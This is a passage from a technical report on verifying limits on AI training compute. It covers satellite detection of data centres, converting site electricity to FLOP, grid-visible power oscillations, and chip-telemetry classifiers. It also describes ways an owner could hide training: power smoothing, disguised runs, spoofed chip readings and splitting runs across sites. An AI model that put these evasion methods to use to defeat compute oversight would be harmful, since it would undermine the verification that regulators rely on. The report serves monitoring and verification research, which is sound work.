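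They conclude that satellites can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The main experimental evidence comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

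Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit. If the classifier could recognise half of all small data centres, it would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample had no missed site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so performance could change anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites.

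A search would also depend on the classifier's false-alarm rate, which they do not give. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of buildings, a search of a million would produce 10,000 false alarms. Analysts could reduce that number by checking which flagged buildings used unusually large amounts of electricity, since a building that looks like a data centre may not use power like one. For the remaining buildings, Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite and infrared images with inspections.

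Deliberate concealment would make sites of every size harder to detect. Even without concealment, the smaller sites matter for the strictest treaty proposals, because 1,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days while drawing roughly 1 MW.

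## From electricity used to operations performed

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computation from its power much as the CIA estimated enriched uranium production from electricity use. They multiply power by time, subtract the electricity not used for computing, and divide the rest by the energy used per operation. Energy per operation is the most uncertain term in this calculation, as energy per SWU was in the uranium estimates.

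The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission, presents two ways to estimate training compute. The parameter-based method uses the model's size and the amount of training data, and the hardware-based method uses the chips. An outside observer does not know the model's size or the amount of data, and so can use only the hardware-based method, with electricity use in place of a chip count.

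### The conversion for a 100 MW site

The full conversion is

operations = site energy ÷ PUE ÷ server overhead × peak operations per joule × utilisation

Dividing a facility's energy use by its PUE gives the energy used by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other losses. Server overhead is the ratio of that energy to the energy used by the AI chips alone. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.74 by multiplying two factors: 1.53 for the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors and memory, and 1.14 for equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. Both factors come from specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems, so they are less certain for other equipment.

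Peak operations per joule is the chip's peak speed divided by its rated power, because one watt is one joule per second. For an H100 rated at 700 W, this is

1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 2.83 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

The table works through the conversion for a site that draws 100 MW for 90 days, with a PUE of 1.2.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Site energy: 100 MW × 7.776 million seconds | 7.78 × 10¹⁴ joules |
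| Divide by a PUE of 1.2 | 6.48 × 10¹⁴ joules |
| Divide by a server overhead of 1.74 | 3.72 × 10¹⁴ joules |
| Multiply by 2.83 × 10¹² FLOP per joule | 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

About 68,400 H100s would do this much computation if they ran at their peak 8-bit speed for the whole 90 days. Less than half of the site's electricity reaches the chips.

Errors in the overheads have little effect on the result. Raising the PUE to 1.4 lowers it to 9.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the group calculated the power needs of earlier clusters, uses an overhead of 1.82 from the specifications of an H100 server. Using that figure would lower the result by 4 per cent. An analyst who distrusts both overheads can set them to 1, which assumes that all the electricity reaches the chips and raises the ceiling to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

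It matters more whether 100 MW is the site's capacity or its actual consumption. If it is capacity, Epoch AI's range of 60 to 80 per cent for average consumption would reduce the ceiling to between 6.3 × 10²⁶ and 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Chip generation, number format and utilisation

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same, including the overheads. The rows for chips and number formats assume full utilisation.

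| Input changed | Value | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | A100, 300 W version | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| | H100 | 1.05 × 10²⁷ |
| | B200, 1,000 W | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Number format on an H100 | Standard 32-bit | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| | Reduced-precision 32-bit (TF32) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| | 16-bit | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| | 8-bit | 1.05 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of an H100 at 8 bits | 1.3% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| | 28% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
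| | 44% | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| | 100% | 1.05 × 10²⁷ |

The three Nvidia chips span three generations, but their efficiency differs by only slightly more than a factor of two. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives a maximum of 2.25 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt for the company's top-performing chips, which corresponds to the B200. The 8-bit figure is twice as high. The paper's dataset dates from January 2026, so an analyst setting an upper limit for a new site should allow for more efficient chips.

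Number format matters much more, because chips can process short numbers faster than long ones, as each needs less circuitry and less data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for the A100 from 19.5 trillion operations a second with standard 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, a 32-fold difference. California's threshold counts every operation equally, so a developer can move closer to it without using more electricity by switching to shorter numbers.

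A chip's power draw can be a poor guide to the number format it is using. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues report a test by the US National Laboratory of the Rockies in which H100s ran a standard supercomputer benchmark that solves large systems of equations with 64-bit numbers. Each chip drew about 695 W, almost its full rating, while performing 42 trillion operations a second. With the same power, it could perform 47 times as many 8-bit operations at the data-sheet speed.

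Frontier developers have little reason to train with 64-bit numbers, so the practical range is narrower. Older chips and some methods use 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the peak speed. For inference, Epoch AI considers a 4-bit format more likely, and newer chips can process 4-bit numbers even faster than 8-bit ones. An upper limit on all computing at a site would therefore have to be higher than one for 8-bit training.

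Utilisation is hard to observe from outside because it depends on software. The utilisation figures in the table come from single-chip training tests by Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*. They calculated it as

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, a typical model requires roughly six operations per parameter, plus a term that grows with the length of the text. The numerator counts only the operations that the model's design requires. If the software repeats a calculation to save memory, the numerator includes it only once, even though the chip uses electricity both times.

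Average utilisation on the six chips ranged from 28 to 44 per cent when each processed 128 pieces of training text at once, but was below 1.3 per cent when each processed one at a time. Developers avoid such inefficient settings when they can, but even an optimised run on current hardware can fall below 28 per cent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips. The run reached 858 trillion useful operations a second per chip, about 19 per cent of the chip's 8-bit peak of roughly 4,500 trillion.

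The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many internal networks. This saves arithmetic, but the chips must still store and update every network. The software also recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, which reduced speed by about a fifth in a separate comparison. At the B300's rated power of 1,100 W, the run performed 0.78 trillion useful operations per joule. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs 1.13 trillion if it also draws its rated power. A newer chip therefore doesn't guarantee more useful training from the same electricity, although it raises the upper limit for a site.

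These variations compound. Suppose an analyst knows only that the chips are somewhere between A100s and B200s, that training used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and that utilisation was between 28 and 44 per cent. The estimate in the example then ranges nearly sevenfold, from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above California's threshold of 10²⁶ and below the 10²⁷ at which two of the treaty proposals would ban training, so the estimate could still be useful if the analyst knew that all the chips had trained one model.

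### Power at partial load

The table assumes that a chip draws its full rated power at any utilisation. This is appropriate when the analyst starts from the site's capacity, which determines roughly how many chips it can hold. With metered consumption, the analyst also has to consider how much power each chip was drawing:

operations per joule = peak operations per joule × utilisation ÷ share of rated power

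For example, a chip that runs at 40 per cent utilisation and draws 80 per cent of its rated power performs half as many operations per joule as its peak rating implies. If every chip at the example site ran this way, the site would need about 85,500 chips to use the same energy. They would perform 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, rather than the 4.2 × 10²⁶ that 68,400 chips would perform at the same utilisation.

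When a chip's utilisation falls, its power use falls much less. When Enskat and Wiesner reduced the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) from 128 to 1, utilisation fell to about 1 per cent, but power fell only to about 60 per cent of its earlier level. Each useful operation therefore took at least 13 times as much energy. A small batch leaves the chip waiting for data from memory, and it still draws a lot of power while it waits.

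*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a similar effect on a server with eight H100s. Changing the batch size for an image classifier lowered average power by 1 kW but quadrupled the total energy used for training. An observer who assumed a fixed energy per operation would have estimated four times as much computation for the lower-power run. The server drew at most 8.48 kW in the tests, although it was rated at 10.2 kW.

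Calibration makes the relationship much more predictable. Enskat and Wiesner carried out almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip and found that power rises roughly linearly with utilisation. With one line per chip type, the average error in predicted power was typically about 10 per cent. With a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size, it fell to about 1 per cent, no more than the variation between repeated measurements.

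But this model predicts power from computation, and small errors can grow when an analyst works backwards. On the A100, each additional percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 W. When a single line was fitted for the whole chip type, the error was 11 per cent, so a reading of 300 W would be uncertain by 33 W, or about 7 percentage points of utilisation. On AMD's MI210, each point added only 1.2 W and the error was nearly 14 per cent, so the same reading would be uncertain by about 34 points, as much as the chip's likely utilisation.

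Nvidia's small L4 chip is an even clearer case. It drew at least about 64 W and is rated at 72 W, so its power could hardly vary. The average prediction error was only 3.5 per cent, the lowest of the six, but one could infer almost nothing about the chip's computation from its power.

### Why operations have no fixed energy cost

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Engineers describe its power as

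P = αCV²f + P_static

where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage, and f is the number of cycles per second. P_static is the power that leaks away even when nothing switches. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, it performs F = Nf operations a second. Kimpson and colleagues rewrite the equation as

P = rF + P₀, with r = αCV² ÷ N

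Here r is the energy per operation, and P₀ includes leakage and all other power that doesn't depend on the computation. Clock speed cancels out of r, so running the same operation faster doesn't by itself change its switching energy. But chips need a higher voltage to run faster, and that energy rises with the square of the voltage.

The other terms also vary. Number format changes both C and N, and an operation needs more energy if its data come from further away on the chip. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements for chips made with an older process, in which different arithmetic and memory operations used from 0.03 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An H100 running at its rated power and peak 8-bit speed uses 0.35 picojoules per operation.

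This also means that a chip may exceed its data-sheet figure for operations per joule by running below its top speed at a lower voltage. If the analyst knows how many chips a site has, their combined peak speed is still a firm upper limit. But an analyst who has only metered energy must assume the lowest plausible energy per operation to set an upper limit. The CIA's analysts had to do the same with energy per SWU.

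The share of the circuits that switch, α, depends partly on the numbers being multiplied. For *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), Gregersen, Patel and Choukse repeatedly multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100, measuring power every 0.1 seconds. They changed the values in the matrices but not the size or number format. Power varied by up to 38 per cent, although each multiplication took the same time to within microseconds, so the same number of operations used different amounts of energy.

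Power was lower when the matrices contained many zeros, repeated values, or values sorted by size. The researchers think this is because fewer bits have to flip between operations, but they had not yet tested that explanation. The trends were consistent on a V100 and an H100. In an earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues found a larger effect on the A100, with power varying by up to 67 per cent for a 64-bit matrix multiplication of fixed size.

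Normal training runs probably differ less than this, because the largest effects came from artificial patterns. Gregersen and colleagues found that changing the spread of ordinary random values hardly changed the power used. But the data can also matter in real training software. Tao and colleagues found that the values being multiplied can affect how long a multiplication takes, and that very large multiplications can reach a power limit that holds down the clock speed.

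Power readings differ slightly even between chips of the same model. Gregersen and colleagues saw readings shift by up to 10 W, on a chip rated at 300 W, when their cloud provider moved them to another machine. Such differences should largely average out over thousands of chips. An effect of the software or data would not, because it would be similar on every chip in a training run.

Baker and colleagues propose to deal with this by multiplying each chip's power over time by an efficiency that inspectors would infer from other measurements, such as temperature, cooling and the chip's wear. They warn that choosing those measurements and calculating the efficiency from them would not be straightforward.

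### From one server to a whole site

Vercellino and colleagues measured the power used by servers with four H100s and two ordinary processors, then used the results to simulate an entire data centre. They took a reading every 0.1 seconds during three kinds of work: adapting the language model Llama-2 70B to new data, training the image generator Stable Diffusion, and answering prompts with Llama-3 70B.

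The chips in each server were rated at a combined 3,520 W, and each server drew about 420 W when idle. Power fluctuated widely during training; for example, 16 servers training Stable Diffusion drew between about 12 and 48 kW. The researchers link these swings to periodic evaluations of the model, when it generated images in short bursts of intense computation separated by quieter periods.

The researchers then simulated a year at a site with about 2,840 of these servers, rated at 10 MW not counting cooling. They took the pattern of jobs from Shanghai AI Laboratory records and assigned the measured power profiles to the jobs.

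| Average share of servers in use | Average power | Share of the site's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 24% |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 36% |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 47% |
| 80% | 5.91 MW | 59% |

These figures lie almost exactly on a straight line:

average power ≈ 1.2 MW + 5.9 MW × share of servers in use

The 1.2 MW is the idle power of the whole site. Because of this idle power, an analyst who divided consumption by the site's rating would slightly overestimate the share of servers that were busy at the low end of the table. At the high end, the same calculation would give 59 per cent when 80 per cent were busy. The site never drew more than about 73 per cent of its rating, even with every server in use. A simulated 1 MW site for answering prompts peaked at 80 per cent of its rating.

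Some of the difference between capacity and average consumption at real AI data centres may therefore come from busy chips drawing less than their rated power, as well as from idle time and maintenance. But the simulations used only one type of server and a few workloads, and the researchers did not check the results against meter readings from a commercial site. The table also counts a server as busy whether its chips run at 1 or 40 per cent utilisation, so it doesn't show how many operations the chips performed.

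Server overhead also changes with the load. The servers in this study use 1.26 times as much power as their AI chips alone at full rating, and about 1.45 times as much when idle. These ratios leave out smaller components. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) also found that ordinary processors, memory and network connections add substantially to a server's power during training. A fixed factor such as 1.74 therefore best suits a site near its peak.

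### Estimating training FLOP on small machines

Two small experiments in 2026 tested the conversion directly by estimating the FLOP in training runs and comparing the estimates with known totals. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small Nvidia chip and a power limit of 25 W. It was too small to train a useful language model, so a script ran the same kinds of calculation on random tokens. The script varied features such as the model's width, number of layers and text length.

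To find the true number of operations, software recorded the size of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. The estimator used the energy consumed and the amount of data moving to and from memory, not the recorded sizes.

Of 26 configurations, the researcher used the 21 that kept the chip active at least 80 per cent of the time. The researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 of them, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this with 200 random divisions. The average error was 4.5 per cent, but in 59 per cent of the divisions at least one of the seven test runs had an error above 10 per cent.

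The second experiment used two V100s, an older data-centre chip, connected by Nvidia's NVLink. The researcher tried 91 configurations, kept the 88 that passed the same activity test, and measured each ten times. All used 16-bit numbers. The estimator can be written as

FLOP = (E_net − a × memory traffic − b × link traffic − P_overhead × time) ÷ energy per FLOP

E_net is the energy that the two chips used beyond their idle power. The constants a and b are the energy needed per unit of data moved to and from memory or between the chips. P_overhead is the extra power that any job requires regardless of its size. The numerator should then be the energy used for arithmetic alone.

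For calibration, the researcher measured idle power directly and fitted the other constants to two-thirds of the configurations, whose true FLOP totals were known. They then tested the result on the remaining third, again using 200 random divisions of the configurations.

| Estimator for the two V100s | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory traffic and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Power and memory traffic | 15.1% |
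| Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all the signals | 10.4% |

Surprisingly, the extra signals made the simple estimator worse. Memory traffic and computation may have risen together in these runs, which would make it hard to estimate the energy used by each separately. The neural network also used the length of the run and ratios between the signals, and it could model nonlinear relationships. Half of the network's errors were still above 10.4 per cent.

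The power-only result is encouraging because it suggests that inspectors might not need detailed data on memory or network traffic. But all the readings came from inside the machine. Sensors on the chips' circuit boards measured the power used by the chips but not by the rest of the computer, and Nvidia's software reported memory and link traffic. The estimator also used the chips' activity readings to determine when each run started and ended. A meter outside a data centre would measure the chips' power together with the power used for cooling, other equipment and any other work on the site.

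Sensor readings can also be unreliable. Yang et al. (2023) ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, and Nvidia's monitoring tool gave readings from 80 to 200 W. Longer runs reduce such errors. Calibrating with the same sensor can remove a constant bias, but an external meter would need a separate calibration.

The activity test did not ensure that the runs were equally efficient, either. Nvidia's tool reports the percentage of time in which a chip is doing something, which can be high while utilisation is low. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, this percentage was already 40 to 55 per cent on Nvidia chips when utilisation was about 1 per cent.

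A government could calibrate an estimator at home if it knew which chips a foreign site used and could buy the same ones. This would be easier than reproducing a secret Soviet diffusion plant, although it would not work for custom chips that their owner doesn't sell. The government would also have to guess the number format, batch size and software, and the error from a wrong guess would not average out over many chips.

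The errors above are for ordinary training runs. When the researcher altered the workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and the worst estimate was 41 per cent too low. To allow for an error that large, an inspector enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to question any run estimated above 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues, who analysed readings from a trusted meter outside the chips, conclude that power alone constrains computation only weakly.

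## Telling training from other computing by load patterns and electromagnetic emissions

A data centre's total electricity use doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or serving users. Second-to-second changes in its power use may be more informative, because training makes thousands of chips work and wait at the same moments. Engineers at a US utility have recorded this pattern from the grid, but data centre operators are trying to remove it because large, regular swings can damage power equipment.

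### Why chips in a training run rise and fall together

A developer who trains a model on many chips usually gives each chip its own share of the data. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describe how a training step then proceeds:

1. In the forward pass, each chip runs its data through the model to produce predictions.
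2. In the backward pass, it calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to reduce the errors.
3. The chips exchange and average these changes, so that every copy of the model receives the same update.

No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete. A chip draws close to its rated power during the two passes, but its power can fall almost to the idle level during the exchange. Developers can overlap some of the exchange with calculation, but most training still pauses noticeably. These dips can occur about once a second or only once every few tens of seconds. Power also dips when the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model kept in case of a failure.

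*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating.

Chips that serve users do not have to wait for one another at a shared step. Requests arrive at different times and take different amounts of work, so one chip's pauses tend to coincide with another's busy periods. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* shows the same contrast in two charts with one row per chip. Ordinary data centre work appears as random speckle, while training appears as solid bands across all the rows.

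The difference grows with the number of chips. If each of N chips has power that varies with a standard deviation of σ, the total varies by

σ × √N if the chips are independent  
σ × N if they move together

In the 50,000-chip example, each chip's power switches between two levels 560 W apart. If a chip spent half its time at each level, the standard deviation of its power (σ) would be 280 W. The standard deviation of the total would be 14 MW if all the chips switched together, but only about 63 kW, or 0.3 per cent of the average load, if they switched independently. User demand also rises and falls over the day, but over much longer periods than a training step.

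### Swings in large clusters and how operators smooth them

Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which means cycles of about a third of a second to five seconds. They report that a single data centre's power can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases.

Meta has seen the same effect at a 150 MW site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in five buildings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power swings of individual chips add up across the site when one training job uses most of them. The chips peak milliseconds apart, which hardly blurs a cycle that lasts a second or more.

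Such swings worry grid operators because a load that rises and falls at a natural frequency of the generators or long transmission lines can build up an oscillation. These frequencies are typically below 1 Hz for long lines and between about 1 and 2.5 Hz for neighbouring generators, so both overlap with the range that Choukse and colleagues measured.

Some utilities now limit how much a site's power can oscillate. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Southern Company, a US utility, sets a limit of 10 MW for oscillations from 0.1 to 5 Hz and a stricter limit of 2.5 MW for faster ones, up to 55 Hz.

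Operators can meet such limits in several ways. The table combines results from Choukse and colleagues, Ardestani and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues.

| Method | How it steadies the power | What remains of the swing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations | Software gives chips extra work when their activity drops | No visible training pulses in Meta's test on a large cluster | Under 3% of training performance at Meta, under 5% in Microsoft's version, plus extra electricity |
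| Power floor in GB200 chips | The chip keeps drawing a set minimum, up to 90% of its rating | Changes between 90% and 100% of the rating, with brief peaks of about 110% | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with a 90% floor |
| Batteries in or beside the racks | They charge during dips and discharge during peaks | An 80% drop became a gradual change over tens of seconds in a 10 kW prototype | Extra hardware |

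Filler calculations are already in commercial use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes running them alongside real training jobs. Oracle prefers them to the smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks, which it says lasts only one to two years, depending on use.

Smoothing also removes evidence of training, even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. If the chips in the 50,000-chip example had a 90 per cent floor, the swing would shrink from 28 MW to about 3.5 MW, apart from the brief peaks. That would satisfy Southern Company's limit, but a sensitive instrument might still detect it. Meta's result suggests that filler calculations can remove much more of the swing. A steady load is therefore poor evidence that no training is taking place, although a regular swing can be evidence of training.

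Filler calculations and power floors also use electricity without advancing the training. An analyst who converted the site's energy into training operations would count this electricity as useful work.

Choukse and colleagues also urge developers to consider training methods that synchronize chips less tightly. These methods could reduce the power swings without extra energy or equipment, although earlier attempts sometimes made the models less accurate.

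### What grid instruments have recorded

The best evidence that training can be detected from outside a site comes from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's large cluster of data centres. Its engineers used phasor measurement units, which typically record the grid's voltage and current 30 times a second.

Dominion collected more than a year of data on a 100 MW AI training load. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) shows two months of it as a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly the current varies at each frequency over time. The main cycle was slower than 1 Hz, and lines at 0.4 Hz (one cycle every 2.5 seconds) and 0.8 Hz appeared for days at a time and then vanished. The 0.8 Hz line, at twice the frequency of the other, probably arose because the power did not rise and fall in a smooth wave.

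The pattern changed every few days, and some patterns returned later. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to changes in scheduling and training settings. They also wrote a program that detects when the pattern changes. It compares the spectra of successive one-minute windows, which overlap by half, and divides the record wherever the difference is large enough to justify a new segment. In three hours of data from July 2025, the program marked the start and end of all five bursts of a faster pattern and made no false divisions in the quiet periods. The researchers checked these results against the spectrogram, not against the owner's records of what the chips were doing.

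Dominion already knew that the site was an AI training load, so this was not a blind test of whether grid data can reveal training. The program also finds changes in a signal without identifying their cause. When engineers first saw the 0.4 Hz cycle after a power outage, they mistook it for a stability problem, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. A long record showed that it came from the site's workload.

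Other equipment can also produce regular oscillations. At another Dominion site, which was not used for AI training, the backup power system malfunctioned and caused oscillations above 14 Hz for more than two hours. The same recording showed a voltage dip every second and a burst of activity from a nearby electric arc furnace. Even a clear change in power can be ambiguous. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical from the grid.

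Readings in ordinary utility records are too infrequent to show the cycle. In *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026) studied 46 Dominion transformers at 12 substations over two summer days. Their original readings were about four seconds apart, but capturing a 0.4 Hz cycle requires one at least every 1.25 seconds. They then averaged the readings over each hour, which is long enough for 1,440 cycles.

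With the hourly data, they could separate transformers that mainly served homes and ordinary businesses from those that served data centres. The first group's daily range was about four to five times as large. They also found groups that seemed to match different kinds of data centre, but concluded that they could not classify them precisely, partly because one transformer may supply several kinds of customer. These records would therefore not show which data centres were training AI.

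The instruments also belong to the utility, so a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or its own sensor on the same grid. Slow oscillations can travel far through a grid. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2019 disturbance that oscillated at 0.25 Hz and affected generators hundreds of miles away. It began at a faulty power plant in Florida, where Choukse and colleagues put the oscillation at about 200 MW. Detecting a very large training run from a distance this way is therefore physically plausible, but no published study appears to have done it.

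### Adding up many halls

An instrument at a large campus measures many halls at once. Suppose a campus has 25 halls that each draw 10 MW on average and swing by 4 MW when training. The table applies the earlier rule for independent and synchronised loads to this campus.

| What the halls are doing | Approximate combined swing | Share of the 250 MW load |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 train one model in step | 100 MW | 40% |
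| Each trains a different model | 20 MW | 8% |
| One trains and the others serve users | 4 MW | 1.6% |

In the last case, the other 24 halls do not cancel the 4 MW swing, but their irregular changes may hide it in a plot of total power. A spectrum can help because it concentrates the energy of a regular cycle at one frequency and spreads irregular changes over many. With one minute of data, an analyst can separate cycles whose frequencies differ by about 0.017 Hz, and with longer recordings, closer ones if each cycle stays steady. The analyst might therefore find several training jobs in one signal, and could tell from their frequencies how often each pattern repeated, but not how many operations the chips performed in each cycle.

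Measurements from several sites could also show whether they were working on the same model. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a measure based on power readings taken once a second. They remove slow trends from each site's readings and calculate what share of the remaining variation follows a single common pattern. If N sites vary equally and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the share is

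(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

For three sites, this is 0.33 if they are unrelated, 0.67 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they move exactly together. The calculation also shows which sites contribute most to the common pattern.

This could partly counter splitting a forbidden training run among many small sites, because the sites' power use would rise and fall together. But the observer would need readings from the right substations, and the developer could make the shared pattern weaker by having the sites exchange updates less often. Chaudhary and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. They also describe power spiking when chips communicate, whereas production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia show it dropping. The method responds to simultaneous changes across sites in either direction, but its accuracy on real loads remains unknown.

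### Supply lines and magnetic fields at close range

Someone who can place equipment inside a data centre can learn about other people's computers from a shared power supply line. In *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2018) studied buildings where several companies keep their own servers on one power system. They asked whether a malicious tenant could tell when the others were using the most power, and then add enough load to overload the system.

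Modern servers contain a circuit that shapes the current they draw. It switches on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second, which creates small ripples in the current. Because the power lines have resistance, these ripples also appear in the voltage that neighbouring servers receive. The ripples grow as a server uses more power. The attacker in Islam and Ren's study measures them with a small sensor inside the power supply of one of its own servers. The sensor takes at least 200,000 readings a second, and software filters out the 50 or 60 Hz supply frequency.

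In a prototype of a small shared data centre, an attacker's estimates of the other tenants' power had a correlation above 0.90 with the true values and a delay of about one second. The study did not try to identify the tenants' work, but an attacker could still see many of the slower power dips during training with that delay.

The attacker needs equipment on the same power distribution system, which an outside observer would not have. The grid instruments that Dominion used are also thousands of times too slow to record the ripples. Methods based on the servers' heat or fan noise work only within about 5 to 10 metres, according to Islam and Ren.

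Magnetic fields can reveal much more, but only when measured very close to a chip's wiring. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, Maia and colleagues (2022) recovered a neural network's topology, or how its layers connect, from the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cables. Arefin and Serwadda (2025) inferred a chip's activity from power measurements at a computer's USB and HDMI ports. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites both studies.

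Distance quickly weakens this kind of signal. A power cable carries current in one direction along one wire and back along another, so the two wires' magnetic fields largely cancel. Further away, the remaining field falls roughly with the square of the distance, so moving a sensor from 1 cm to 10 m would weaken one cable's field by a factor of about a million. The fields of thousands of other cables would also overlap with it. Even if a sensor could measure the combined field, that field would at best follow the site's total power, which a grid instrument can measure more directly.

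No published study appears to have identified AI training, or recovered a model's structure, from electromagnetic emissions measured outside a data centre. Even the Oak Ridge work on a reactor's magnetic field used sensors at the site.

### Identifying training from readings on the chip

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well software could identify training with data from the chip itself. They used nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides without slowing the chip:

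- power draw and temperature
- how busy the processor and the memory are, and how much memory is in use
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer

The measurements were recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Almost half of the training runs were disguised in some way.

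The software divided each run into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including average power, how much the power varied, and whether its pattern repeated at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, learned from labelled examples and then classified runs that were not among them.

The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of those from training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others as training. At that rate, 10,000 chips serving users would produce about 310 false alarms in every window, so an inspector would have to combine results over many chips or longer periods. Shortening the window to five seconds hardly reduced the accuracy.

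Changes over time were essential for identifying training. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 kinds of work other than training, mostly inference, and compared how much calculation each did per unit of data moved from memory. About 35 per cent fell within the range typical of training, so this ratio alone would have produced many false alarms.

The classifier did not always transfer well from one chip to another. Its accuracy was consistently above 90 per cent when it learned from one data-centre chip and was tested on another, but often fell below 50 per cent when it learned from one consumer chip and was tested on data-centre chips. When it learned from eight chip models and was tested on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent for every chip. That figure may overstate how well the classifier handles unfamiliar hardware, because the other eight chips had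 probably run many of the same programs. All nine chips were also made by Nvidia, so the test does not show whether the method would work on Google's or Huawei's chips.

The classifier caught most disguised training runs of a kind it had not seen before, but its success varied widely with the disguise.

The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, and Rahman and Tajdari note that they did not test systems serving many users at once. This gap is important because serving users is probably the most common use of a large AI data centre other than training.

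The result also depends on the readings being genuine. They pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so an owner who wanted to hide a training run could replace them with readings recorded during harmless work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore propose reading the sensors in a way the owner cannot alter, digitally signing the data, and checking that nobody has changed the monitoring software. Existing chips would need new security features before a government could rely on this method against a determined owner.

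An independent power meter could catch some false readings. For 49 kinds of work on one desktop computer, the researchers compared the chip's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary work, the wall reading was about

0.97 × reported chip power + 76 W

The meter therefore tracked changes in the chip's power well on average, although individual readings typically differed from this line by about 38 W. In a data centre, a single meter covering thousands of chips would be a much weaker check, because a false reading from a few chips would hardly change the total.

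As in the V100 experiment, the sensors were inside the machine. Of the nine readings, an outside observer would have only power, as a total for the whole site.

### Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work

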